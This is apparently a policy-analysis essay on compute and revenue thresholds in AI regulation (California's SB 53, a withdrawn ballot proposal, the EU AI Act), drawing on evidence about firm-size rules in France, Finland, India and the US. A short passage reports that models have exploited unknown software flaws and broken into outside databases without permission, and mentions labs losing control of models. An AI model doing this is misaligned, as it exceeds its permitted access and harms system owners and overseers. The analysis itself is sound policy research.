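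Besides passing the scale test, the company had to do most of its frontier research in California or employ at least 100 people there on frontier AI. It also had to control a system that the commission considered capable enough to cause serious harm. Until the commission wrote its own definition, a system would count if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, could pass professional exams in three of five fields (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis), or could work on complex tasks without human help for more than 48 hours. A company whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train therefore met the capability condition and half of the scale test.

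When writing its permanent definition, the commission would have had to consider the compute a model uses each time it runs. Ansari found that existing thresholds leave this out. However, the proposal would not have covered a model after its developer released the weights for anyone to use and modify, although the developer would have had to assess the risks before the release.

Covered companies would have had to submit a safety plan and notify the commission before making their systems more capable, and the commission could have limited that expansion if the plan was inadequate. The state's official summary, in the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties on the companies.

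The proposal never reached voters. The state cleared it for signature-gathering on 4 February 2026, and it needed 546,651 signatures by 3 August. On 26 February a state official told county election offices that its proponent had withdrawn it, but *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026) gives no reason. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), Oldham blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". OpenAI had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate Oldham's connections, including a stepsister who is a senior employee at Anthropic. Oldham called the family connection a coincidence and said he had written the proposal himself with help from chatbots, mainly to raise awareness. Anthropic said it had no part in the proposal and opposed it.

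The dispute was about who supported the proposal, which was withdrawn before anyone had to apply its six measures to a real company. The withdrawal is therefore no evidence about whether such a test would work.

### Four companies under three tests

Four invented companies show what the extra measures change. Each does its AI research in California and sells or offers its model in the EU. The first is the retailer from the earlier comparison, with $5 billion in sales and a shopping assistant trained with 10²⁴ operations. The second is a lab with no revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has raised $600 million, spends $300 million a year, employs 200 people and is valued at $3 billion. The third is the same lab after investors have raised its valuation to $12 billion. The fourth is the small lab with $30 million in revenue, 12,000 business customers in Europe and a model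 trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

| | SB 53 | Ballot proposal, interim rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | nothing | not covered | basic duties |
| Lab valued at $3bn | basic duties | not covered | systemic-risk duties |
| Same lab valued at $12bn | basic duties | covered | systemic-risk duties |
| Small lab with 12,000 business customers | nothing | not covered | basic duties, possible designation |

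The retailer is exempt from the heavier duties everywhere, as most people would want. In California, the compute test alone is enough to exempt it. The revenue test's only added effect is to exempt companies such as the lab that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The ballot proposal also exempts that lab, then covers it after its valuation changes for reasons unrelated to its model. Valuation makes little sense as a measure of danger, though a valuation threshold can be defended because a lab worth $12 billion can afford more safety work.

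### "And" fixes one kind of error and worsens the other

A law can exempt a developer it should cover or cover one it should exempt. Adding a second measure reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Which one it reduces depends on whether the law requires both measures or accepts either.

In a hypothetical example, a compute test misses 10% of the developers that a law should cover, and a revenue test misses 30%. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, a law that covers only developers who meet both thresholds would miss 37% of those it should cover (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

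| Rule | Misses, of those it should cover | Catches, of those it should not |
|---|---|---|
| compute only | 10% | 20% |
| revenue only | 30% | 20% |
| compute and revenue | 37% | 4% |
| compute or revenue | 3% | 36% |

The errors are related, because companies that can afford huge training runs often have high revenue too, so the real changes would be smaller than if the errors were independent. For any pair of measures, requiring both can never reduce the number of missed developers, and accepting either can never reduce the number wrongly caught. SB 53, SB 27 and Anthropic's framework all require a company to meet both a compute test and a size test before the heavier duties apply, so they accept more misses in exchange for fewer needless burdens. That is the wrong choice if missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, as LawAI's argument for compute as a first filter implies.

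A law covering every company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or had more than $500 million in revenue would cover the retailer and thousands of other firms that have never trained a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more careful version, with one threshold for general ability and separate ones for particular dangers, and crossing any one of them would be enough. They also consider letting expert regulators quickly exempt companies that a threshold catches by mistake. The EU's rules are already similar, since they can also cover a model by designation and they let the provider contest the presumption.

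### What each added measure costs in clarity

Developers know their training compute in advance. The ballot proposal would have required them to track five more quantities, some of them vague. The valuation of a private company is partly guesswork between funding rounds. "AI-enabled products or services" could cover all of an online shop's sales, if software recommends the goods, or none of them. Lawyers could also dispute whether AI is a "substantial portion" of a bank.

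The EU's list avoids such arguments by leaving the decision to officials, but this makes the outcome harder to predict. The lab with 12,000 business customers cannot work out from the seven criteria whether the Commission will designate its model. It learns how many customers it has only after the release, when it is too late for some of the systemic-risk duties, such as testing before launch, to be of much use. Brundage and colleagues concede that crude proxies like compute and revenue are often easier to administer, and more predictable for companies, than direct measures of what a system can do. They think this is partly why governments keep using them.

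A law could use several measures by giving each duty its own threshold, rather than combining the measures into one formula. The duty to protect a model's weights from theft could depend on compute or test results, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whether its owner earned $5 million or $5 billion. The duty to watch for bias and other harms from wide use could depend on the number of users. Revenue could decide only how much paperwork a company must produce, since paperwork is where a fixed cost hurts a small company most.

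Under such a law, the lab that had no revenue but used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model would have to guard that model as carefully as Google guards its own, but could write a much shorter report about it. The company would still have to check several thresholds, but each would be a single number attached to a single duty, and nobody would need to weigh users against operations. Legislators would have to decide the purpose of each duty. SB 53 takes a small step toward this approach, since compute alone triggers incident reporting, while the safety framework requirement also depends on revenue.

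## Whether a small developer poses a small risk

Lighter duties for small developers do little damage if those developers cause little harm. Supporters of California's revenue test largely assume that small developers cause little harm, and its critics don't. Governments have long assumed the same of small factories and employers when exempting them from rules, and researchers have checked that assumption against records of emissions and deaths.

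"Little harm" can mean little harm in total or little harm per unit of output. A bakery with ten staff emits less carbon than one with a thousand, but it may emit more per loaf. If it does, an exemption that moves business from the large bakery to small ones raises emissions overall.

### Pollution

Small firms together cause a large share of pollution because there are so many of them. Schmidt (2023), in *Digital technologies and the green transition of SMEs and entrepreneurs*, a paper for the OECD, puts their share of greenhouse gas emissions from EU businesses at 37% to 40%. The 37% figure varies by country, from 25% in Poland to 57% in Slovenia. No single small firm adds much to the total, but a climate rule that exempted all of them would miss more than a third of business emissions. Their share of emissions is still well below their share of sales, which Schmidt gives as 59%, mainly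 because few small firms refine oil or make steel.

These figures can't show whether a small firm pollutes more than a large one that does the same work. Few small firms measure their emissions, so the OECD took the total for each of 42 sectors and divided it between small and large firms by their share of output or employment. If small firms produce 30% of the value in furniture-making, the method assigns them 30% of its emissions, which assumes that small and large furniture makers emit the same amount for each unit of value they produce.

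Studies of individual plants disagree on whether small plants pollute at a higher rate than large ones. Dasgupta, Lucas and Wheeler (2002), in *Plant size, industrial air pollution, and local incomes*, found that Mexican plants with 20 or fewer employees emitted significantly more airborne particles per employee than larger plants in the same sector. *Organizational Size and Pollution*, a study of the American chemical industry, found that large plants released toxic chemicals at a higher rate than small ones, especially if they were branches or belonged to a major firm. Both results may be right, since the countries, industries and pollutants differ. American surveys from 1974 to 2005 show that larger plants spent more on pollution control per unit of output, perhaps partly because small plants faced looser rules or enforcement.

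Size may not be the best measure of risk. Among about 25,000 American factories that reported toxic releases between 1998 and 2012, about 4% accounted for at least half of the releases in their industries. Releases were still concentrated after researchers adjusted for factory size. A regulator looking for the worst polluters would have done badly with a size threshold that targeted only large factories or only small ones.

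### Deaths at work

The evidence on workplace deaths is more detailed, and it distinguishes small workplaces from small firms, which people often confuse. In *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) studied 17,481 deaths that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, investigated between 1992 and 2001. They left out assaults and road crashes, which OSHA generally doesn't investigate. The deaths per 100,000 manufacturing workers were as follows.

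| Employees in the whole firm | Sites with 1–19 workers | Sites with 20–49 workers | Sites with 50–99 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 500–999 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 250–499 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 100–249 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 50–99 | 24.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 | |
| 1–19 | 3.4 | | |

The table's rows show that small sites are more dangerous than larger sites of the same firm. The first column shows that small sites are safest when the smallest firms own them. A ten-person workshop that was a whole company had a death rate of 3.4, while a ten-person branch of a company with 60 employees had a rate about seven times as high. Mendeloff and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that having the owner on the premises may make people more careful.

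So exempting small firms would have covered some of the safer workplaces in manufacturing, while exempting small sites would have covered the most dangerous ones. But even the smallest firms were less safe than sites with 1,000 or more workers, whose rate of 1.1 was a third as high.

Small construction firms have half of the industry's deaths but just over a third of its workers, according to Risk & Insurance's *Small Construction Firms Account for Half of Industry Fatalities*, so their death rate per worker is nearly twice that of larger firms. Non-fatal injuries are harder to compare because small employers are known to under-report them. In 2024, sites with ten or fewer employees reported 0.8 injuries that led to lost working days per 100 full-time workers, sites with 11 to 49 reported 1.2, and sites with at least 1,000 reported 0.4.

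Mendeloff and colleagues also found that at sites of every size, most deaths involved serious violations of OSHA's standards. The rules were aimed at the right hazards, and the smallest sites broke them more often. The researchers still doubted that OSHA should inspect small sites more, because five visits to sites with 20 workers take far longer than one visit to a site with 100. That reason hardly applies to AI, because very few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and a regulator could visit all of them.

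### When one incident is enough

Each small firm adds a little to total emissions and workplace deaths, and the totals depend on how many firms there are and how careful the average one is. But each catastrophe covered by SB 53 is a single incident that one developer can cause.

The number of developers still matters. If developer $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the developers' risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

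$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

Exempt labs can pose a greater risk as a group than large labs, even if each exempt lab is less risky. In a hypothetical example, five large labs each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and twenty exempt labs each have a 0.2% chance. The chance that at least one large lab causes a catastrophe is about 2.5%, compared with about 3.9% for the exempt labs. With only three exempt labs, the exempt labs' combined chance falls to about 0.6%. An exemption could therefore be harmless while few companies qualify for it and become dangerous as cheaper chips increase their number.

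The more important question is whether $p_i$ is lower for a lab with low revenue. $p_i$ depends on what the model can do, how many people can use it, and how well the developer guards and tests it. Revenue is a fair guide to the number of users, since a company with $5 billion in sales usually has far more customers than one with $50 million. But it is a poor guide to what the model can do, especially under SB 53, where the revenue test applies only to developers that have already met the compute threshold.

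Evidence from factories could support the view that small developers are either more or less careful than large ones. A small lab has fewer people to test its model and watch for intruders, but its founders may know about every experiment, much as the owner of a small workshop knows every machine. If that is why the smallest manufacturers are safe, the labs to worry about may be those that have outgrown their founders' supervision but not yet built a safety department. Nobody has the data to check this for AI.

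### Small companies with large budgets

DeepSeek is the usual counterexample to the idea that small developers are harmless. Bommasani and colleagues chose it as their example of a small developer, and wrote that many small organisations can build "hugely influential and potentially risky" models. Their list of notable frontier models in March 2025 included DeepSeek's R1 alongside OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

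DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that a developer with few employees can build one of the best models. It is weaker evidence against California's revenue test, which matters only above 10²⁶ operations. If R1 took fewer, the compute test would exempt DeepSeek whatever its revenue. Bommasani and colleagues go no further than "potentially risky", and they do not present tests of whether R1 could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

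Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a clearer case for the revenue test. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024, and it has offices in California and Tel Aviv. In July 2026 it had no revenue and did not plan to sell AI products in the near future, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 (*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*, 2026). Its LinkedIn page showed 33 people. It had raised $7 billion, and investors had valued it at about $30 billion the year before.

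That month the chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI expected the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first model might be close.

At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of today's leading models, costs $560 million. The $7 billion that SSI had raised before the Nvidia deal would pay for twelve such runs. But if SSI trains a model that size while it has no sales, California will put the company in the lighter tier. Nvidia's revenue would not change that unless its stake gave it control of SSI.

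*A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes another lab that, like SSI, had no product. It raised $1 billion in nine months at a valuation of $6 billion.

None of this makes either lab dangerous. SSI says that its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and customers can't misuse a model that a lab doesn't sell. But someone could still steal the model, or the lab could lose control of it while using it for research. SB 53 requires large developers to address both dangers in their safety frameworks. These are probably the law's most useful duties for a lab that sells nothing, but such a lab is exempt from them.

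### Labs that trail the leaders

Most small developers have neither $7 billion nor a leading model. The case for exempting them is that their models reach a given ability after the leaders' models do, when everyone knows more about that ability. The longer the delay, the more protection it gives.

A simple model gives a rough idea. Let the cost of training a model to some fixed level of ability fall by a factor of $f$ each year, and let a small lab have $1/k$ of the budget that the leader needed to get there first. The small lab can afford the same ability after

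$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln f} \text{ years.}$$

| Yearly fall in the cost of training | Lab with a tenth of the leader's budget | Lab with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The 13-fold row uses an estimate of how fast the price of using a model falls, not the cost of training one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That cost can fall without training getting any cheaper. For example, a company can train a small model to imitate a large one and then answer each question at a fraction of the price, but somebody first had to pay to train the large one. So 13-fold is probably too fast for the cost of training from scratch, and the delays in the bottom row are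 probably too short for a lab that starts from nothing.

Many labs build on the work of others. A lab can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation, which lets it skip part of the leader's work and catch up sooner. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now trail the leading models by months rather than years. It is disputed how much of this is due to distillation, and some of the developers of these models are large companies, so the gap does not show how close a small lab could get on its own.

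Whether a delay of a few months is enough depends on the danger. If a leading model learns to find a new type of software flaw, its developer can warn the companies affected, and many of them can fix their programs before weaker models catch up. Preparing for a new pathogen means developing and making vaccines and tests, which can take years, so an exemption that is reasonable for software flaws could be reckless for pathogens.

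Defenders of the exemption can also argue that a trailing model adds little danger if better models are already on sale. This argument only partly fits California's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer is not excused because another company's AI already gives the same help. The distinction makes sense because the provider of a leading model can refuse a request or close an account. Someone who has downloaded a slightly weaker model can train it further until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot prevent that.

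### The record so far

The record so far favours the exemption, because new dangerous abilities have tended to appear first at the best-funded companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment of how SB 53 should work in practice, notes that risks which used to be hypothetical are now documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the richest developers, have both disclosed break-ins by their models. If the worst abilities keep appearing first at the richest companies, the heavier duties already fall where they can do the most good.

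Companies that come later can also copy safeguards that others have paid to develop, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering out dangerous answers, and they can learn from published frameworks what to test for. A small lab that does this is safer than the first lab to reach the same ability. But it may not be able to copy everything. SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity or public safety, which probably includes details of how they block help with biological weapons. A lab that publishes its weights also cannot rely on filters that run on its own servers.

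The record has a more basic weakness, because the big companies run the most tests, employ the most people to look for trouble, and in California must publish summaries of what they find. A lab in the lighter tier has no duty to look, so it might not know that its model could help someone make a pathogen, and if it did know, it could often keep quiet. A regulator would therefore hear mainly about dangers at large companies even if small companies were just as dangerous.

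Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future laws, and list which companies to cover among the main decisions in implementing it. Exempting small developers on the assumption that they are safe means collecting less evidence from them. Incident reports make up for only a little of this loss. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but SB 53 only encourages reports about models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

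The California Legislature found that "in the future" models from smaller companies "or that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk", so lawmakers were treating the exemption as a judgment about 2025. SB 53 uses different tests to exempt small companies and companies behind the frontier. A lab like SSI could be small without being behind the frontier, and the argument from delay gives no reassurance about such a lab. The Legislature did not specify in the finding what evidence would show that new legislation was needed.

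### Testing the models of exempt developers

Mendeloff and colleagues could compare firms because they had data on 17,481 deaths. Nobody wants to wait for a similar record of AI catastrophes, and even one or two would be weak evidence about the average small lab. The practical alternative is to measure models' abilities before they cause harm. Evaluators would test each model whose developer falls below the revenue threshold, using the tests that leading labs run on their own models, such as those for hacking or help with pathogens, and publish the results with dates.

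A series of such results would show how far exempt models actually lag behind leading ones on each danger. If leading models pass a test of hacking skill in one spring, and the first exempt model passes it three years later, the exemption adds little risk from hacking. If the exempt model passes by that autumn, its developer should probably have the heavier duties too. The tests would have to be repeated to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Evaluators would also have to try stripping out each model's safeguards, as a malicious user would.

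Government testers could carry out risk evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that pre-release testing by the American and British governments' AI safety institutes could help settle which evaluations to trust. They also point out that outsiders can repeat a risk evaluation more easily than a developer's own count of its training compute. Evaluators need only download the files to test an open-weight model, but to test a model that a company sells access to, they need an account and the company's permission.

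Labs that release nothing are the difficult case because an evaluator cannot test unreleased models, such as SSI's, unless the developer agrees or a law requires it. SB 53 does not require any developer to allow such testing. Requiring all developers, whatever their revenue, to let a government tester examine any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would close that gap. This would take some staff time at a small lab, and the state would pay the fixed cost of the testing.

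## Whether firms stay small to avoid the rules

An exemption can change how large companies choose to be. If crossing a threshold costs a company more than the extra business brings in, it does better to stop just below. Economists call such a jump in a firm's total cost a notch. To detect its effects, they look for bunching, an excess of firms just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was before California's legislature, predicted such effects from the bill's $500 million revenue test. The post says thresholds bring "cliff effects that distort firm growth" and can leave fewer challengers to the largest companies. Its example is France, where employers take on new duties at 50 employees.

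### What happens at 50 employees in France

In the years these studies cover, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff committee with its own budget), form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and follow a costlier procedure for large layoffs. Gourio and Roys (2014) pooled tax data for 1994 to 2000 in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* and found 9,916 records of firms with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51.

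Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this kind of gap to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, managers differ in ability, which they write as $\alpha$. A manager who employs $n$ workers produces $\alpha f(n)$, and each extra worker adds less than the one before because the manager's attention is limited. With a wage of $w$, the manager's profit is

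$$\pi(\alpha) = \max_n \begin{cases} \alpha f(n) - wn & \text{if } n \le 49 \\ \alpha f(n) - \tau w n - F & \text{if } n \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

The rules add a fixed cost, $F$, and make every worker more expensive by a factor $\tau$ slightly above 1. They don't apply to managers whose ideal firm has fewer than 50 workers. Very able managers accept the costs but hire somewhat fewer people than they would without the rules. Managers in between would run a firm of 50 or 60 people without the rules, but with them they earn more by stopping at 49.

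The data come from the tax returns of French firms between 1995 and 2007, and the main estimate uses about 200,000 manufacturers in 2000. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly with size, forming a straight line on logarithmic scales. A fixed cost would bend this line only near the threshold of 50 workers, whereas a cost per worker lowers the whole line above it, because every regulated firm is a little smaller than it would have been. The whole line above 50 was lower in the French data, and Garicano and colleagues inferred from the size of the drop that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

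The estimated fixed cost was minus 94% of one worker's yearly wage. Hiring the 50th worker therefore costs a firm 50 × 2.3% − 94%, or about 21% of a yearly wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the records firms must keep may also help them run the business better.

These estimates imply that, if wages stay the same, a manager who would otherwise employ about 66 people does equally well by stopping at 49 or by accepting the rules and employing 59. The range is wide for such a small cost because the last few workers a firm hires add little profit.

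The 2.3% estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly a firm's returns fall as it grows. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

### What the French rules cost the economy

According to the published abstract, Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 1.3% of GDP if wages can fall freely and 3.4% if they can fall only partly. In the flexible case, firms being the wrong size accounts for almost none of the loss (0.02% of GDP). The rest is the money and time that firms spend on compliance. The calculation treats this spending as wasted because workers in firms just above 50 employees do not accept lower pay, which one might expect them to do if they valued the councils and committees. But the calculation leaves out benefits to anyone else, such as lower public health costs if the safety committees prevent accidents.

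The harm is greater when wages are partly rigid because firms then cut jobs, about 140,000 on the main estimate. Garicano and colleagues consider this case the realistic one for France, which has a high minimum wage and strong unions. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and are exempt from the rules.

A 2013 draft by Garicano and colleagues, using data from 2002 to 2007, put the loss below 1% of GDP with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones. Gourio and Roys report that the draft estimated a tax of only 1.3%, which helps to explain the lower figure. The higher figure came from assuming that wages could not fall at all. Gourio and Roys show that, under this assumption, a 1.3% tax on the 70% of workers in larger firms is enough to cut employment by about 4.5%, because firms in the model react very strongly to labour costs. The published version has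 a larger tax but a smaller upper figure, because it lets wages fall by 70% of the amount they would if fully flexible.

### A yearly cost or a one-off cost

Gourio and Roys used similar data and found that the rules cost far less. They suspected that most of the burden comes from learning the rules and setting up the committees, which a firm does once. In that case, a firm that has already been above 50 employees has little reason to avoid going back. The data partly support this. Among all firms, 2.4 times as many had 49 employees as had 50, but the ratio was about 1.5 among firms that had once had more than 55.

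Gourio and Roys estimated that France's rules for firms with 50 or more employees impose a one-off cost of about one year's average salary and a continuing payroll tax of only 0.04%. Removing the rules would raise output by less than 0.3%, and by about a tenth of that if new firms can enter freely. Garicano and colleagues doubt that the cost is mainly one-off, because in their data firms that had reached 50 employees in the previous five years still bunched clearly at 49. The disagreement matters for the total cost, since a one-off cost delays growth while a yearly cost can stop it for good.

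Gourio and Roys also used their model to test other thresholds. If the rules applied to every firm, output would fall by 2.5% and the number of firms by 7.9%, so exempting small firms is much better than exempting nobody. Moving the threshold from 50 to 75 employees would raise consumption only about a fifth as much as abolishing the rules would.

### Fewer workers or fewer declared workers

All of these estimates rely mainly on the employee counts that firms declare on their tax forms. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the counts from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of firms just below the threshold and about 70% of those just above it declared fewer workers than they had. The most common false figure was 49.

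The false figure is useful because few people can check it. The legal headcount is hard to calculate, and a union looking for firms without a works council usually has only the published figure. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared size passed 49. An error in the headcount box on the tax form carries no tax penalty. In the fuller working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) compared firms on both sides of the threshold and concluded that the threshold may have only limited effects on their growth.

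Garicano and colleagues thought cheating could not explain much. France had about one labour inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more staff. Working hours per employee rose just below the threshold, from about 1,650 a year to 1,710, and firms have no obvious reason to lie about hours. Moreau (2019), in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, took a middle position and found bunching 20% to 25% smaller after allowing for evasion. Some firms probably did stay small, but the original estimates of the cost look too high.

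The same problem is more serious in India, where firms with ten or more workers must register, meet safety standards and pay social insurance. In *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption*, Amirapu and Gechter (2020) estimated that these rules raise the cost of a worker by 35%. Relying on the reported headcounts would have given an estimate of 101%. They therefore left out firms near the threshold, reasoning that a firm with 11 workers can pass for one with 9 but a firm with 60 can't. Estimated costs were higher in states with more corruption, perhaps because inspectors there invent violations to extract bribes.

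### Effects on growth

Bunching shows only firms that stopped right at the threshold. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, argue that bunching misses most of the damage, because a firm that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base. They studied a Finnish rule, in force from 1973 to 2009, that raised the payroll tax rate by about 2.5 percentage points for firms whose buildings and equipment lost more than €50,500 of value a year.

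In a simple version of their model, firms are either small or large. Suppose 2% of small firms become large each year and 8% of large firms become small. In the long run 20% of firms are large, since 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. If a threshold deters a fifth of the firms that would have grown, only 1.6% of small firms become large each year, and the long-run share of large firms falls to 16.7%. There are then a sixth fewer large firms at every size, including sizes far from the threshold.

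In Finland, Jysmä and colleagues found 18% fewer firms above a tax threshold than there would have been without it, and the shortage extended to firms more than eight times the threshold size. Employment and output were about 10% lower at the affected firms. The usual method, which compares firms above and below the threshold before and after the reform, found almost no effect because it treated firms that stayed below the threshold to avoid the tax as unaffected by it. The researchers also used data from before 2009 to predict what would happen without the tax, and their prediction closely matched what happened after it was abolished.

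Firms that stay small to avoid the rules may also invent less. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines French exporters whose foreign markets suddenly grew. Most of them patented more in response, but the increase was much smaller among firms just below 50 employees. The published version puts the loss of innovation across the economy at 5.7%. The loss was confined to small improvements. Firms with a radical idea went ahead, presumably because a big success would carry them well past the threshold. The study also relies on declared headcounts, so some of the firms it places just below 50 may have been above it.

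Some American pig farms have stayed small to avoid pollution rules. In 2003 the federal government tightened its water-pollution rules for farms with at least 2,500 pigs. Government researchers compared farm censuses from 2002 and 2007, according to The Pig Site's *Strict Rules Limit Farm Size* (2012), and found a sharp drop in the number of farms at the 2,500-pig threshold only after the change. By 2007 an estimated 8% of farms near the threshold were staying below it to avoid the rules. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, found that most of these were new farms that opened just under the limit. In an earlier paper, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (2010), they found that farms grew 23% less in states where compliance cost more.

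*Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025), a study of Iowa, found that the rules still cut ammonia in the water downstream of large pig farms by 6 to 8 percentage points.

### Thresholds that leave no visible mark

Many thresholds produce little or no bunching of firms just below them. India's most controversial labour law requires employers with more than 100 workers to get government permission for layoffs, but Amirapu and Gechter found only a small effect at 100 workers, which they could not distinguish from zero. Moreau found that firms hardly reacted to France's 20-employee threshold. Garicano and colleagues list studies of Italy, Portugal and Sri Lanka in which firms grew more slowly just below a threshold but the overall distribution of firm sizes barely changed.

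They suggest that patchy enforcement, poor data or many overlapping rules could hide the effect. Aghion and colleagues think the spike is visible in France because officials and unions enforce the law strictly there. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on false headcounts, which suggests that the spike is visible partly because enforcement is weak. The Finnish evidence suggests that a smooth distribution of firm sizes doesn't prove a threshold is harmless. The cost of crossing the threshold matters most, and the cost that would lead AI developers to stay small can be roughly estimated.

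### Would a lab stop at $500 million?

Suppose SB 53's heavier duties cost a lab $C$ a year, and the lab makes a profit of $m$ on each extra dollar of sales. A lab that would otherwise earn $R$ gives up $m(R - 500)$ million dollars by stopping at $500 million, and it saves $C$. Stopping pays only if

$$R < 500 + \frac{C}{m}.$$

With the $5 million cost assumed earlier and a margin of 20%, $C/m$ is $25 million. Only a lab whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $525 million gains by staying under the threshold. A lab that would have $600 million in revenue would give up $20 million of profit to save $5 million.

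The table gives the highest revenue at which stopping pays, for other costs and margins.

| Yearly cost of the duties | 10% margin | 20% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $510 million | $505 million | $502 million |
| $5 million | $550 million | $525 million | $510 million |
| $20 million | $700 million | $600 million | $540 million |

The French firms are a reason to take the 10% column seriously. Their managers gave up workers who brought in barely more than they cost, and a lab may likewise have to cut prices or advertise heavily to win its last few customers. If the margin starts at 20% and falls steadily to zero at the size the lab would otherwise choose, it averages 10% and the range doubles. The $20 million row could become realistic if more states add duties such as Illinois's yearly audit.

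The number of labs that land in the range depends on how fast they grow. Suppose a group of labs all grow at the same rate, and their revenues last year were spread evenly below $500 million. The table shows what share of the labs that cross the threshold would land within $25 million of it.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Share landing between $500 million and $525 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
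| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |
| 400% | about 1% |

Leading AI companies have grown at rates near the bottom of this table. Anthropic said in 2025 that its annualised revenue had risen from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. At that pace, a lab's annualised revenue would go from $500 million to $525 million in about a week. By comparison, a French manufacturer that adds a worker or two a year can spend a decade between 50 and 66 employees.

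Fast growth also weakens the Finnish argument. In Finland, the damage built up because each year the threshold deterred a large share of the firms that reached it from growing further. If an AI threshold deters only one lab in twenty, the long-run shortage of large labs will be small. The threshold is much more likely to deter a lab that grows by 10% a year, but few companies growing that slowly are likely to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

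Investors give a lab another reason not to stay below the threshold. If they value it at ten times its revenue, giving up $25 million of sales lowers its valuation by $250 million. Saving $5 million a year in compliance costs forever is worth only about $50 million at an interest rate of 10%.

Some of the cost of SB 53 may be one-off, like the cost of the committees in Gourio and Roys's account. A lab must write its safety framework once but review it every year. If the whole $5 million were a one-off cost, waiting a year would save only the interest on it, about $500,000 at 10%. The lab would then hold its revenue to $500 million only if that revenue would otherwise be below $502.5 million.

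Labs have easier ways to stay under the threshold than turning customers away. A lab heading for $510 million in sales could sign $10 million of contracts in January instead of December and put off the heavier duties for a year. Like declaring 49 workers, this changes the reported figure but not the business. A lab that doubles its sales every year could do this at most once. A lab might also split into several companies, although California counts affiliates together.

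The newsletter's warning about challengers is therefore weak for the revenue test at any plausible cost. The post also points to the roughly 9,100 American companies that had more than $500 million in sales in 2024. These companies can't escape the revenue test, and any that trained a very large model would owe the full duties from the start. The law gives them a reason to license a model instead of building one, but the author concedes that nearly all of them would do that anyway because building one is so expensive.

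### Stopping just below a compute threshold

A company can limit its compute more easily than its revenue, because it decides how long to train a model but can't be sure how much its customers will buy. It can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations if it wants to, and like the new pig farms, it can choose its size before it starts.

How much it gives up depends on what the extra training is worth. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds $v$ to a model's value, after paying for the chips, and that crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs $C$. A developer that would otherwise use $X$ operations stops at the threshold if

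$$v \log_2 \frac{X}{10^{25}} < C.$$

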